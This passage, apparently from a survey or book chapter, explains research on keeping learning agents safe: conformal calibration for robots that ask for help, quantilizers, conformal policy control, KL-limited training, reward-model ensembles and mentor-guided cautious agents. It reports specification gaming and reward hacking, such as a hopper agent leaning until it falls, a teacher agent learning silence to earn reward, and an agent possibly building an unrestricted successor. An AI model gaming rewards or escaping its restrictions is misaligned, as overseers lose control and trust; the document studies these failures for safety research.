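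In a system called KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. A cutoff calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios determines which options stay in the prediction set. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Ordinary coverage is a suitable guarantee for the robot and the person together. If the person always answers correctly, the two can choose a wrong step only when the right one is missing from the set, so with 85% coverage they choose correctly in at least 85% of scenarios. The 85% guarantee does not apply separately to the scenarios where the robot acts alone.

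The researchers tested the system on two physical robots, using Google's PaLM 2-L language model. One robot sorted toy food in several steps, according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The other tidied up in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target for correct plans | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
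| Correct plans if it never asked | 41% | 62% |

Both robots reached their targets, but they asked for help most of the time. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of trials, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from trials in which it acted alone, it was wrong in about 39% of those.

The kitchen robot also planned more tasks correctly than it completed, because it sometimes chose the right step but failed to carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the robot can do whatever it decides to do, that the text given to the language model describes everything relevant in the room, and that people answer honestly and correctly.

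In a test with GPT-3.5, an older model, the probabilities were poor because the model favoured options D and E regardless of their content. The system still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but it had to ask for help in 86% of scenarios.

Tasks with several steps need a different kind of calibration, since each step affects the next. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the complete sequence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this guarantee still holds only on average, and that exchangeability is less plausible when an agent takes a series of actions.

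Later systems try to ask fewer questions or account for more kinds of failure. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so that the robot asks less often at the same coverage. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed, so the threshold accounts for errors in execution, such as dropping an object, as well as errors in planning.

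*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with failed movements more directly. The robot generates ten possible movements and uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict the result of each. A vision-language model then compares descriptions of these results with the instruction. If the prediction set contains a single result, the robot carries out that movement. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only the option "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movement, and learns from the correction.

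The vision-language model tended to be overconfident when all ten movements had the same result. For example, a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of her dominant hand, and every movement puts it in the right-hand hole. The researchers have the model first list what the person might mean, including that she might be left-handed. The model then gives "none of the above" a reasonable probability.

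The researchers calibrated the system on 80 scenarios, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. When the task was to place a cup in a bin, people had to intervene for about 6% of the robot's working time, compared with 16% for an older method that asks for help when several networks disagree about how to move. Such networks can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every grasp would work, so disagreement among hypotheses is a poor reason to ask for help unless it concerns something that matters to the person.

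Coverage reached the 85% target in simulation and in both physical tasks, but each test used only 40 scenarios. A result of 34 out of 40 is compatible with a true coverage of about 70% to 94%.

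## When the agent chooses its own cases

The robots that asked for help did not write their own instructions, so the researchers could draw the test scenarios from the same source as the calibration scenarios. A burrito agent, however, chooses which burritos to make from the region where it is certain, so the ones people eat are not a random sample of that region. Premise 3 is that this selection does no harm.

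The premise is true of any region without false positives. One example is the set of cases that all the hypotheses classify as positive, provided that the true concept is among the hypotheses and the labels are correct. If the designer is only 99% sure that both assumptions hold, the probability of a bad burrito is still at most 1%, however the agent chooses, because it can serve a bad burrito only if one of the assumptions is false.

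If an assumption is false, the risk of serving a bad tub depends heavily on how the agent chooses. When the true limit was 4 hours and the candidate limits were 2, 6 and 8, the agent became sure that all seven tubs from 0 to 6 hours old were good. Two of them were bad, so an agent that picked at random would serve a bad one 29% of the time. An agent that used the oldest tub first, to reduce waste, would start with a bad one, the tub at 6 hours.

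### The best of 500 recipes

An average guarantee allows a few false positives from the start. Suppose that 0.1% of the recipes in the certain region are unsafe. The agent draws 500 recipes at random from the region, scores each by expected profit, and makes the one with the highest score. Suppose also that every unsafe recipe outscores every safe one, as when the harmful burritos were the cheapest. The agent then makes an unsafe burrito whenever its 500 candidates include at least one unsafe recipe. The probability of that is

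1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

| Candidates | Probability that the pick is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The region is the same in every row, and only the amount of searching differs.

This is the worst case. If profit were unrelated to safety, the risk would stay at 0.1% for any number of candidates, and if unsafe recipes tended to score badly, searching would make the agent safer. But there is a general reason to expect searching to increase the risk, which *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) connects with the *optimizer's curse*. When an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value from many uncertain ones, it is likely to pick one it overestimates, even if its estimates are right on average. Rating a poisonous burrito as excellent is an extreme case of such an overestimate.

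Some guarantees hold for one kind of choice but not another. For example, if at least 99.9% of the cases in every block of a rough-set table are good, the agent may choose any block, as long as it then picks a case at random from that block.

### How far choosing can raise the risk

A *policy* gives each possible action a probability. Let π₀ be a safe policy, such as picking a recipe at random from the region, and let π be the policy the agent actually follows. Let ℓ(*a*) be the loss from action *a*, which is never negative. Suppose that π never makes an action more than β times as likely as π₀ does, so that π(*a*) ≤ βπ₀(*a*) for every *a*. Then:

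1. The agent's expected loss is the sum of π(*a*)ℓ(*a*) over all actions.
2. Each term in that sum is at most βπ₀(*a*)ℓ(*a*).
3. The whole sum is therefore at most β times the expected loss of the safe policy.

An agent that takes the best of 500 draws can make a particular recipe only if at least one draw produces it. The probability of that is at most 500 times the probability that a single draw produces it, so β is 500. The bound on the agent's risk is therefore 500 × 0.1% = 50%, and the true figure was 39%. If the safe policy has no risk, the bound is zero for every β, as in the pointwise case.

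The bound also shows how much safer the region has to be if the agent will search it. To keep the final risk at 0.1% when the agent takes the best of 500 recipes, the designer needs a region in which at most one recipe in 500,000 is unsafe. Conformal prediction would need at least 499,999 labelled cases to certify that rate.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed an agent around this limit. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so no action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), an agent that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100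 times. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with the same limit on harm.

In the recipe example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 0.2% reaches the limit exactly. The unsafe recipes fill the top 0.1% and safe ones fill the next 0.1%, so half its burritos are unsafe. If it picks from the top 10%, 1% of its burritos are unsafe.

The proof requires that losses are never negative, but they can be. Suppose 99 recipes in 100 are each worth 1 point more than their score, and the remaining one is worth 99 points less. A recipe drawn at random is worth its score on average. But if the bad recipe has the highest score, an agent that picks from the top 1% makes it every time and gets 99 points less than the score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a cap on how far the score can underestimate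 an action's true value. Without a cap, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tried quantilizers on three simple games, giving the agents a faulty score and human demonstrations. In one, a simulated hopper was supposed to travel forward but earned points for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this score leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. A quantilizer that used the top 1% also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in the hopper game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee.

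Ratios also multiply when the agent makes a series of choices. If it quantilizes six steps separately, picking from the top 10% each time, a complete plan can become a million times as likely as under the base distribution. This may be part of why, as MIRI notes, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids the multiplication, but the base distribution then has to contain enough good whole plans.

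Taylor and colleagues consider the choice of base distribution the main difficulty. A random action from the distribution must be safe, and a random action from its top 1% must be likely to accomplish the task. A region of sure cases with a tested error rate meets the first requirement if the agent can sample from it the same way the testers did. Whether it meets the second depends on how much of the region is useful for the task.

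### Correcting the calibration for the agent's own choices

The bound of β times the risk holds even if the agent most prefers the unsafe cases. A designer who knows how the agent chooses cases can correct for its preferences more exactly.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study an engineer who measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the measurements, and uses the model to design a brighter protein. They call the resulting change in the data *feedback covariate shift*. It has two defining features:

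1. The distribution of new designs depends on the training data, because the engineer's model was trained on them.
2. The relation between a protein and its brightness stays the same, because nature determines it.

Ordinary conformal prediction fails here because the new protein is not exchangeable with the old ones. Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting each old case by how much more likely the design procedure would be to propose it than the original sampling was. The design procedure depends on the training data, so they compute each old case's weight as if that case had been the new design and the new design had been in the training set. They prove that the resulting prediction sets contain the true value at least as often as the designer specified, whatever model she uses.

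Unlike people in most fields, an engineer designing proteins often knows these ratios exactly, because she wrote the procedure that proposes new proteins and may also have generated the training proteins by a known random process. To test the method, the researchers used measurements of all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. They could train a model on as few as 96 proteins, use it to design another, and look up the design's measured brightness.

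The more strongly a design procedure favours high predictions, the further its designs tend to lie from the training data and the larger the prediction sets tend to be. A burrito agent would get {yes, no} more often for its more unusual recipes. If it discards those recipes and keeps designing until it gets {yes}, it has made another selection. Prinster and colleagues point out that the coverage guarantee holds for a given policy, but not once someone uses the sets to choose the policy.

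### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues make the choice of policy part of the calibration. The designer supplies a safe policy π₀ whose average risk is at most some tolerance α, records of what happened under π₀, and an optimised policy π₁, with no limit on its risk. The method combines the two policies by *clipping* the ratio of π₁ to π₀ at a limit β. For each action *a*, it takes the smaller of π₁(*a*) and βπ₀(*a*), then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

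Suppose an agent has three burrito recipes. Recipes A and B are always harmless, but 30% of the burritos made from recipe C make someone ill.

| Policy | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe C | Harmful burritos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Clipped, β = 1 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| Clipped, β = 4 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 5% |
| Clipped, β = 10 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 10% |
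| Optimised | 10% | 10% | 80% | 24% |

The clipped policy matches the safe policy when β is very small and the optimised policy when β is large. When β is 10, recipe C is 33 times as likely as under the safe policy, because dividing by the total after clipping raises every probability. Multiplying the safe policy's risk by β would therefore give a limit of 3% when the true risk is 10%, so the method has to estimate the clipped policy's risk directly.

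If the designer tolerates a risk of 5%, the best β is 4, but the agent does not know that 30% of the burritos from recipe C are harmful. It calibrates β as follows:

1. It starts from the smallest β on a list.
2. It weights each recorded outcome by how much more likely the clipped policy is to produce that action than the policy that did produce it.
3. It adds an imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
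4. If the weighted average loss is at most α, it moves on to the next larger β. If not, it stops and uses the last β that passed.

Suppose the records cover 1,000 burritos made under the safe policy. Ten came from recipe C, and three of those were harmful. At β = 4, each outcome from recipe C counts about 17 times, and the weighted average is 6.6%, including 1.6 percentage points from the imaginary case. The agent would therefore stop earlier, at a β of about 2.9. If only two of the ten had been harmful, it would have stopped at about 4.1, slightly beyond the best value. One outcome makes this much difference because the records contain only ten burritos from recipe C, the recipe that the optimised policy prefers.

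The search starts from the safe side because the estimated risk does not always rise steadily with β. An agent that checked every value and took the largest that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated by chance, another example of the optimizer's curse.

The theorem limits the expected loss of the chosen policy to

α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε

where *B* is the largest possible loss. The number ε measures stability: it is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. With *B* = 1 and α = 5%, an ε of 0.01 gives a limit of just under 6%, and an ε of 0.1 gives 14.5%. The theorem also assumes exact weights. Nobody can compute these in practice after several rounds, so the researchers treat all the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

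One of their three main experiments filtered the claims in medical answers written by GPT-3.5 to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. The share stayed at or below every target they tried, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as existing methods did, often many more. The experiment tested a related method for setting a filter, so it is not evidence about agents that choose their own actions.

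In the second experiment, a program chose which cases to learn from next in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and use of healthcare. The researchers declared some cases forbidden. The program normally chose cases it was unsure about, which led it towards the forbidden ones. Conformal Policy Control kept the rate of violations within the 20% limit while the program's predictions improved. Sometimes the restricted program ended up predicting more accurately than the unrestricted one.

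The third experiment used a small language model to design sequences of 32 symbols, in an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences, which break the task's rules, soon rose above 80%. Moderate control improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But this level of control still allowed a rate above 60%, so the experiment shows that the method can keep to a stated rate and provides little evidence about rates low enough for food.

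Prinster and colleagues state several limits of their guarantee. It is an average over contexts and over draws of the calibration data, so it can help decide whether to deploy a policy across a population, but not whether a particular action is safe in a particular context. If the contexts change, the designer has to recalibrate. She must be able to compute how likely each policy is to take an action. She also needs to start with a safe policy, which can be any policy whose risk she is willing to accept. The clipped policy can never take an action that has zero probability under the safe policy, since β times zero is zero.

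### When people react to the agent

All these corrections assume that an action has the same effects however often the agent takes it, but people may change their behaviour in response. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning about the tank classifier and disguising their tanks to look American, and note that spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters. A supplier who learns which fillings the agent accepts could similarly disguise old chicken. The supplier would change only what the agent can measure, whereas the applicants who studied until they met a published standard became qualified.

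*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a milder version of this problem, in which a car shares the road with a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone around it. Conformal prediction can set the width of the zone from recorded walks. But if the recordings show that a narrower zone is enough, the car will drive closer or faster, the pedestrian will walk differently, and the recordings will no longer apply.

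Their remedy is to update the plan in rounds and add an extra margin for each change. The car starts with a zone wide enough to be safe. It drives, records what pedestrians do, and calculates the width that would have been sufficient under the current plan. Before it adopts a new plan, it adds to that width the most that the change of plan could shift a pedestrian's path. If the calculated width is 1.2 metres and the new plan could shift the path by at most 0.3 metres, the car plans with 1.5 metres. The guarantee holds in every round, with high probability over the recorded data.

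The designer has to know a limit on how strongly people react, which is a much larger assumption than knowing the agent's own policy. That assumption may be reasonable for small changes in a car's speed, but a supplier trying to deceive the agent could respond to a small change in the rule with a completely different delivery.

### When the safe policy is an imitation

The designer of a burrito agent might want its base policy to be a careful cook. The agent cannot compute the probability that the cook would take a given action, so it uses a model that imitates her. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the model may not keep the agent close to the cook.

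They study a common method of training chatbots with rewards, which limits the *KL divergence* between the agent and the original language model, called the base policy. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of taking an action to the base policy's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units called *nats*.

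A ratio limit of β keeps the divergence at or below ln β, but a divergence limit of ln β does not keep the ratio at or below β. With a divergence limit of one nat, an agent could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 9.5%. A ratio limit of about 2.7, which also keeps the divergence to at most one nat, would hold that probability to about 2.7 in a million.

Suppose the cook never serves leftover rice. Her imitator has not seen enough of her work to be sure of this and serves it one time in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the cook, because it sometimes does something she never does. An agent that wants to serve the rice can do so with a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator.

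Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent may be able to use nearly all the nats it needs at the start, rather than 6.9 nats every day it serves the dish, which would soon exhaust any budget. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the cook and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Any hypothesis that fits her record can be extended with a clause such as "but after the first snow in June, do whatever earns the most reward". If it has never snowed in June, both versions fit the record equally well. A clause that takes 20 more bits to write down reduces the weight by a factor of about a million at most, so when it does snow in June, the agent can follow the clause for the rest of its life using about 14 nats in total.

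More data hardly helps, because it only rules out clauses about events that have already happened. There is always another simple event that hasn't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent that requires its hypotheses to agree would abstain when they disagree, but an imitator that averages over them gives the strange behaviour a small probability, which an optimiser can then increase.

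No real system imitates people in this idealised way, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an old language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. The agent was allowed 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the base policy over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply reliably earned a neutral half point. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little.

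With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. But one might expect a policy within 10 nats of Mixtral to resemble something that happens in at least one conversation in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. A language model that compared the transcripts preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The silent policy was simple, but not because it was the best way to earn reward, so the experiment does not test that part of the theory.

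### An imitator that takes the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the cook and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose it has two hypotheses. The first gives probability 0.6 to the cook serving a filling and 0.4 to the cook holding it back, and the second gives 0.5 to each. The imitator then serves the filling with probability 0.5, holds it back with probability 0.4, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

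If the true description of the cook is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does. Any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the cook, and an action she would never take has probability zero. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This method is a graded form of the rule that every remaining hypothesis must agree, and it also requires the truth to be among the hypotheses.

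Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, even approximately. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models, might be a step towards doing so. They are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Searching against an ensemble

Research on reward models supports that reluctance. A *reward model* is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response, and developers use its scores to train language models or to pick the best of several responses. A search for high scores also finds responses that the model overrates. An ensemble of reward models should help, because the models may not all overrate the same responses.

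*From Curiosity to Caution* restates an earlier finding that ensembles reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a policy trained on an ensemble's average score quickly finds responses that some members score too highly. The members' scores differ on those responses, so an agent that acted only when every member gave a high score would not act on them.

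 The cost is another obstacle: *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that most organisations train only one reward model for each domain.

Errors that all the members share leave no such trace. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging helps when the errors of different models are correlated. If each of *J* models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the error of the ensemble's average score has variance

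σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, five models reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and a hundred reduce it only to 50.5%, about as much as two independent models would. Models trained on similar data with similar designs may well have correlated errors. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work in which ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training.

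They also limit how far a search can exploit the remaining error. If an agent takes the best of *K* responses, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, where *v* measures the spread of the ensemble's error, leaving aside any error that is the same for every response. This is about 3.5 standard deviations for 500 candidates and about 5 for 250,000. The limit grows much more slowly than the risk in the recipe example, where ten times as many candidates at first meant nearly ten times the risk, but the formula assumes that very large errors are very rare. A poisonous burrito with a top score is a very large error, and allowing for it would make *v* large.

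Nobody can detect a shared error by studying the ensemble's scores alone. If five models all give a burrito 9 out of 10, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 2 and all five are wrong. Comparing the scores with one stronger model's verdicts is not enough, because random errors in those verdicts look exactly like an error that the five share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside checks can distinguish these two kinds of error, provided that the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. For burritos, a laboratory test and a human taster might be different enough, though no taster could detect botulism toxin.

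## Asking for help and widening the certain region

A laboratory or a taster can check an agent's scores, and each answer also gives the agent information about a case it was unsure of. Its certain region can therefore grow while it works. The agent must get this information without trying anything unsafe, and it must stay safe for as long as it runs.

### Small risks over many steps

Suppose each action has a 99.9% chance of being safe, given that nothing has gone wrong before. The chance that a whole series is safe is 0.999 raised to the number of actions, or about 90% for 100 actions and 37% for 1,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 actions at 1%, the agent needs a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per action.

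The usual standard of success in learning theory does not rule out catastrophe. It is based on *regret*, which is how far a learner falls short of some reference, such as an expert. A learner normally counts as successful if its average regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows. Suppose an agent's risk of catastrophe is 1/√*T* per step. That is 10% in a run of 100 steps and 1% in a run of 10,000, so the average improves. But the chance of completing the run without a catastrophe falls from about 1 in 38,000 to practically zero. Even a risk of 1/*T* per step leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe in a long run. The risk per step has to shrink faster than 1/*T* for the total risk to approach zero.

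### An agent with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor, such as an experienced cook. At each step the agent sees a case and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and the agent's regret is the mentor's probability minus its own. If the cook would avoid catastrophe with probability 99.9% and the agent with probability 99.5%, the regret is 0.004.

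The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Like a KWIK learner, it gets feedback only by asking. It therefore needs some reason to think that an answer about one tub applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. Let *μ*(*x*, *a*) be the payoff of action *a* in case *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be what the mentor would do in that case. For some number *L*, and for any two cases *x* and *x*′,

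|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what she would do in this one. If *L* is 0.01 per hour and the cook has served a filling that was 2 hours old, an agent that serves one at 2.5 hours adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake, but many small mistakes can still add up. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks a mentor for help goes to zero, then in the worst case its probability of causing a catastrophe goes to one, even though the mentor would certainly avoid it.

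A numerical version of their construction shows why. Cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. A coin toss for each section determines which of two actions is right throughout it. The right action has no risk. If *L* is 1, the wrong action can have a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges, for an average of 1 in 40,000.

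An agent that works for a million steps and asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it can only guess, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

This construction needs a mentor whose rule can switch back and forth thousands of times, but a cook's rule about the age of fillings probably switches only once.

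### Acting near past answers

Plaut and colleagues therefore restrict the rules that the mentor might be following. Their agent knows the set of possible rules and works as follows:

1. It gives each rule a weight and picks one at random, favouring those with higher weights.
2. On a small, randomly chosen share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the rules that predicted her action wrongly.
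3. On every step, it checks whether the case is close to an earlier one in which the mentor showed the action that the chosen rule proposes. If not, it asks.
4. If the case is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do. The certain region is in effect the set of cases near past answers, and it widens whenever the agent asks about something unfamiliar.

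The regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero if the set of rules has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, or if it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are *smoothed*. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when one of the rules is right. Inputs are smoothed when an adversary may choose the distribution of each input but may not concentrate it too heavily on any small set. Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, works under the same conditions.

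Rules of the form "edible for up to *t* hours" have a VC dimension of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite if *t* can be any number, because an adversary can keep presenting cases in the middle of the remaining gap. Plaut and colleagues give a separate method for a single scale that works even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. It divides the scale into narrow buckets, asks for help once in each bucket it needs, and reuses the answer. After using a bucket many times, it splits the bucket in half so that it can ask again.

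If the initial buckets have width 1/*g*, the cases span a range *r*, and the mentor's rule divides the scale into at most *K* stretches, the agent asks at most (*r* + 4)*g* questions and has a regret of at most 2*LKT*/*g*². For a rule with one cutoff, *K* is 2. With *r* and *L* both equal to 1, and *g* set to *T*^(3/4), the limits are:

| Steps | Share of steps with a question, at most | Total regret, at most |
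|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.004 |
| 100,000,000 | 5% | 0.0004 |

The total risk relative to the mentor falls even though the agent runs for longer. The agent has to know the length of the run in advance to choose *g*, and it has to ask more questions in total to achieve the lower risk.

### Actions that change what happens next

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same series of cases. But real actions can change what comes next, as when a cook leaves the gas on and burns down the kitchen. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to situations where actions have such effects.

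Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent without help can neither ignore the actions nor safely try them. A common measure of regret misses the damage because it covers only the situations the agent reaches. Once the agent is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so any action counts as optimal. They instead start the agent and the mentor in the same situation, let each act separately, and compare their total rewards.

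Under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches at least the mentor's, while the share of the time it asks for help goes to zero. The conditions now also require similar situations to lead to similar results when the agent copies the mentor. The agent gets only one attempt, and there can be infinitely many situations. The proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs. Because payoffs can't affect its behaviour, the earlier guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. This limits how far the agent can drift into situations that the mentor would have avoided. If the earlier regret is at most 0.004 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's average reward falls short of the mentor's by at most about 0.004.

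The number of features strongly affects how often the agent asks for help. With *n* features and *T* steps, the bound on the share of steps on which it asks shrinks roughly like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound over a million steps is about 3% with one feature and 53% with ten. Reaching 10% with ten features would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could help, since the agent would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

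They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. It also learns nothing from narrow escapes, whereas a person who survives food poisoning may become more careful about food.

### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Another approach replaces distance with a set of models of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that gives each model a probability and updates those probabilities after every observation. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold *β*, say 95%. It then follows the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

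Such an agent is reluctant to try anything new, so it relies on a mentor to show it good strategies. To decide whether to defer, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their probabilities. It then estimates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

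Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two harmless options and one earns more, the agent learns to choose that one more often.

The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has ever served squid in this kitchen. Alongside the true model of the world, there is a second model that makes the same predictions until someone serves squid, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before then can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If *β* is high enough to include the second model, serving squid has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide.

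The designer doesn't have to think of squid, or of any other danger, in advance. But a program must be able to recognise the event from the agent's record of actions and observations, within certain limits on computing time and memory. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model and *c* is the twin's probability divided by that of the true model. If *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand, a *β* of 95% guarantees nothing. Limiting the risk to 1% takes a *β* of 99.99999%. Watching the mentor before the agent starts to act can help, because it may raise the probability of the true model.

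These twins resemble the hypothesis that the cook does whatever earns the most reward after the first snow in June. An optimiser could exploit an imitator that gave such hypotheses some weight, but the pessimistic agent holds back because of them.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, produce similar caution without searching for a worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts by believing they could be as low as −*L*, where *L* is now a large number the designer chooses. The agent maximises its expected reward in the usual way. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose.

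A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower. Suppose *L* is 999, and the agent assigns a probability *p* to its best plan leading to a reward of −999 forever. The plan is worth at most 1 − 1,000*p*, so the agent defers if *p* is 0.2% or higher.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. They do this less and less often, but for longer each time. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, then after a million steps each random turn lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts on its own for about 99 steps between turns. Mentors still choose about 70% of its actions at that point, and about 25% after a billion steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as the best mentor on all but roughly *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps, whereas the 2020 result gave no rate.

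The safety guarantee is also stronger in that it does not depend on the probability of the true model. Let *k* be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises some event. If *L* is at least 2^(*k*+*C*), where *C* is a constant that is the same for all events, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor does. If *L* is 1,000 times this minimum, mentors must cause the event 36 times before the agent's own policy can.

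Protecting against events that are harder to describe requires a larger *L*, about a million times larger for twenty more bits of description. The bound on how often the agent defers out of caution grows in proportion to *L*. That bound is already about 1.4 million steps with the same discount, an *L* of 999 and an initial probability of one in a million for the true model.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out other limitations. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, because its prior includes every environment a computer program could simulate.

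### Widening the region by measurement

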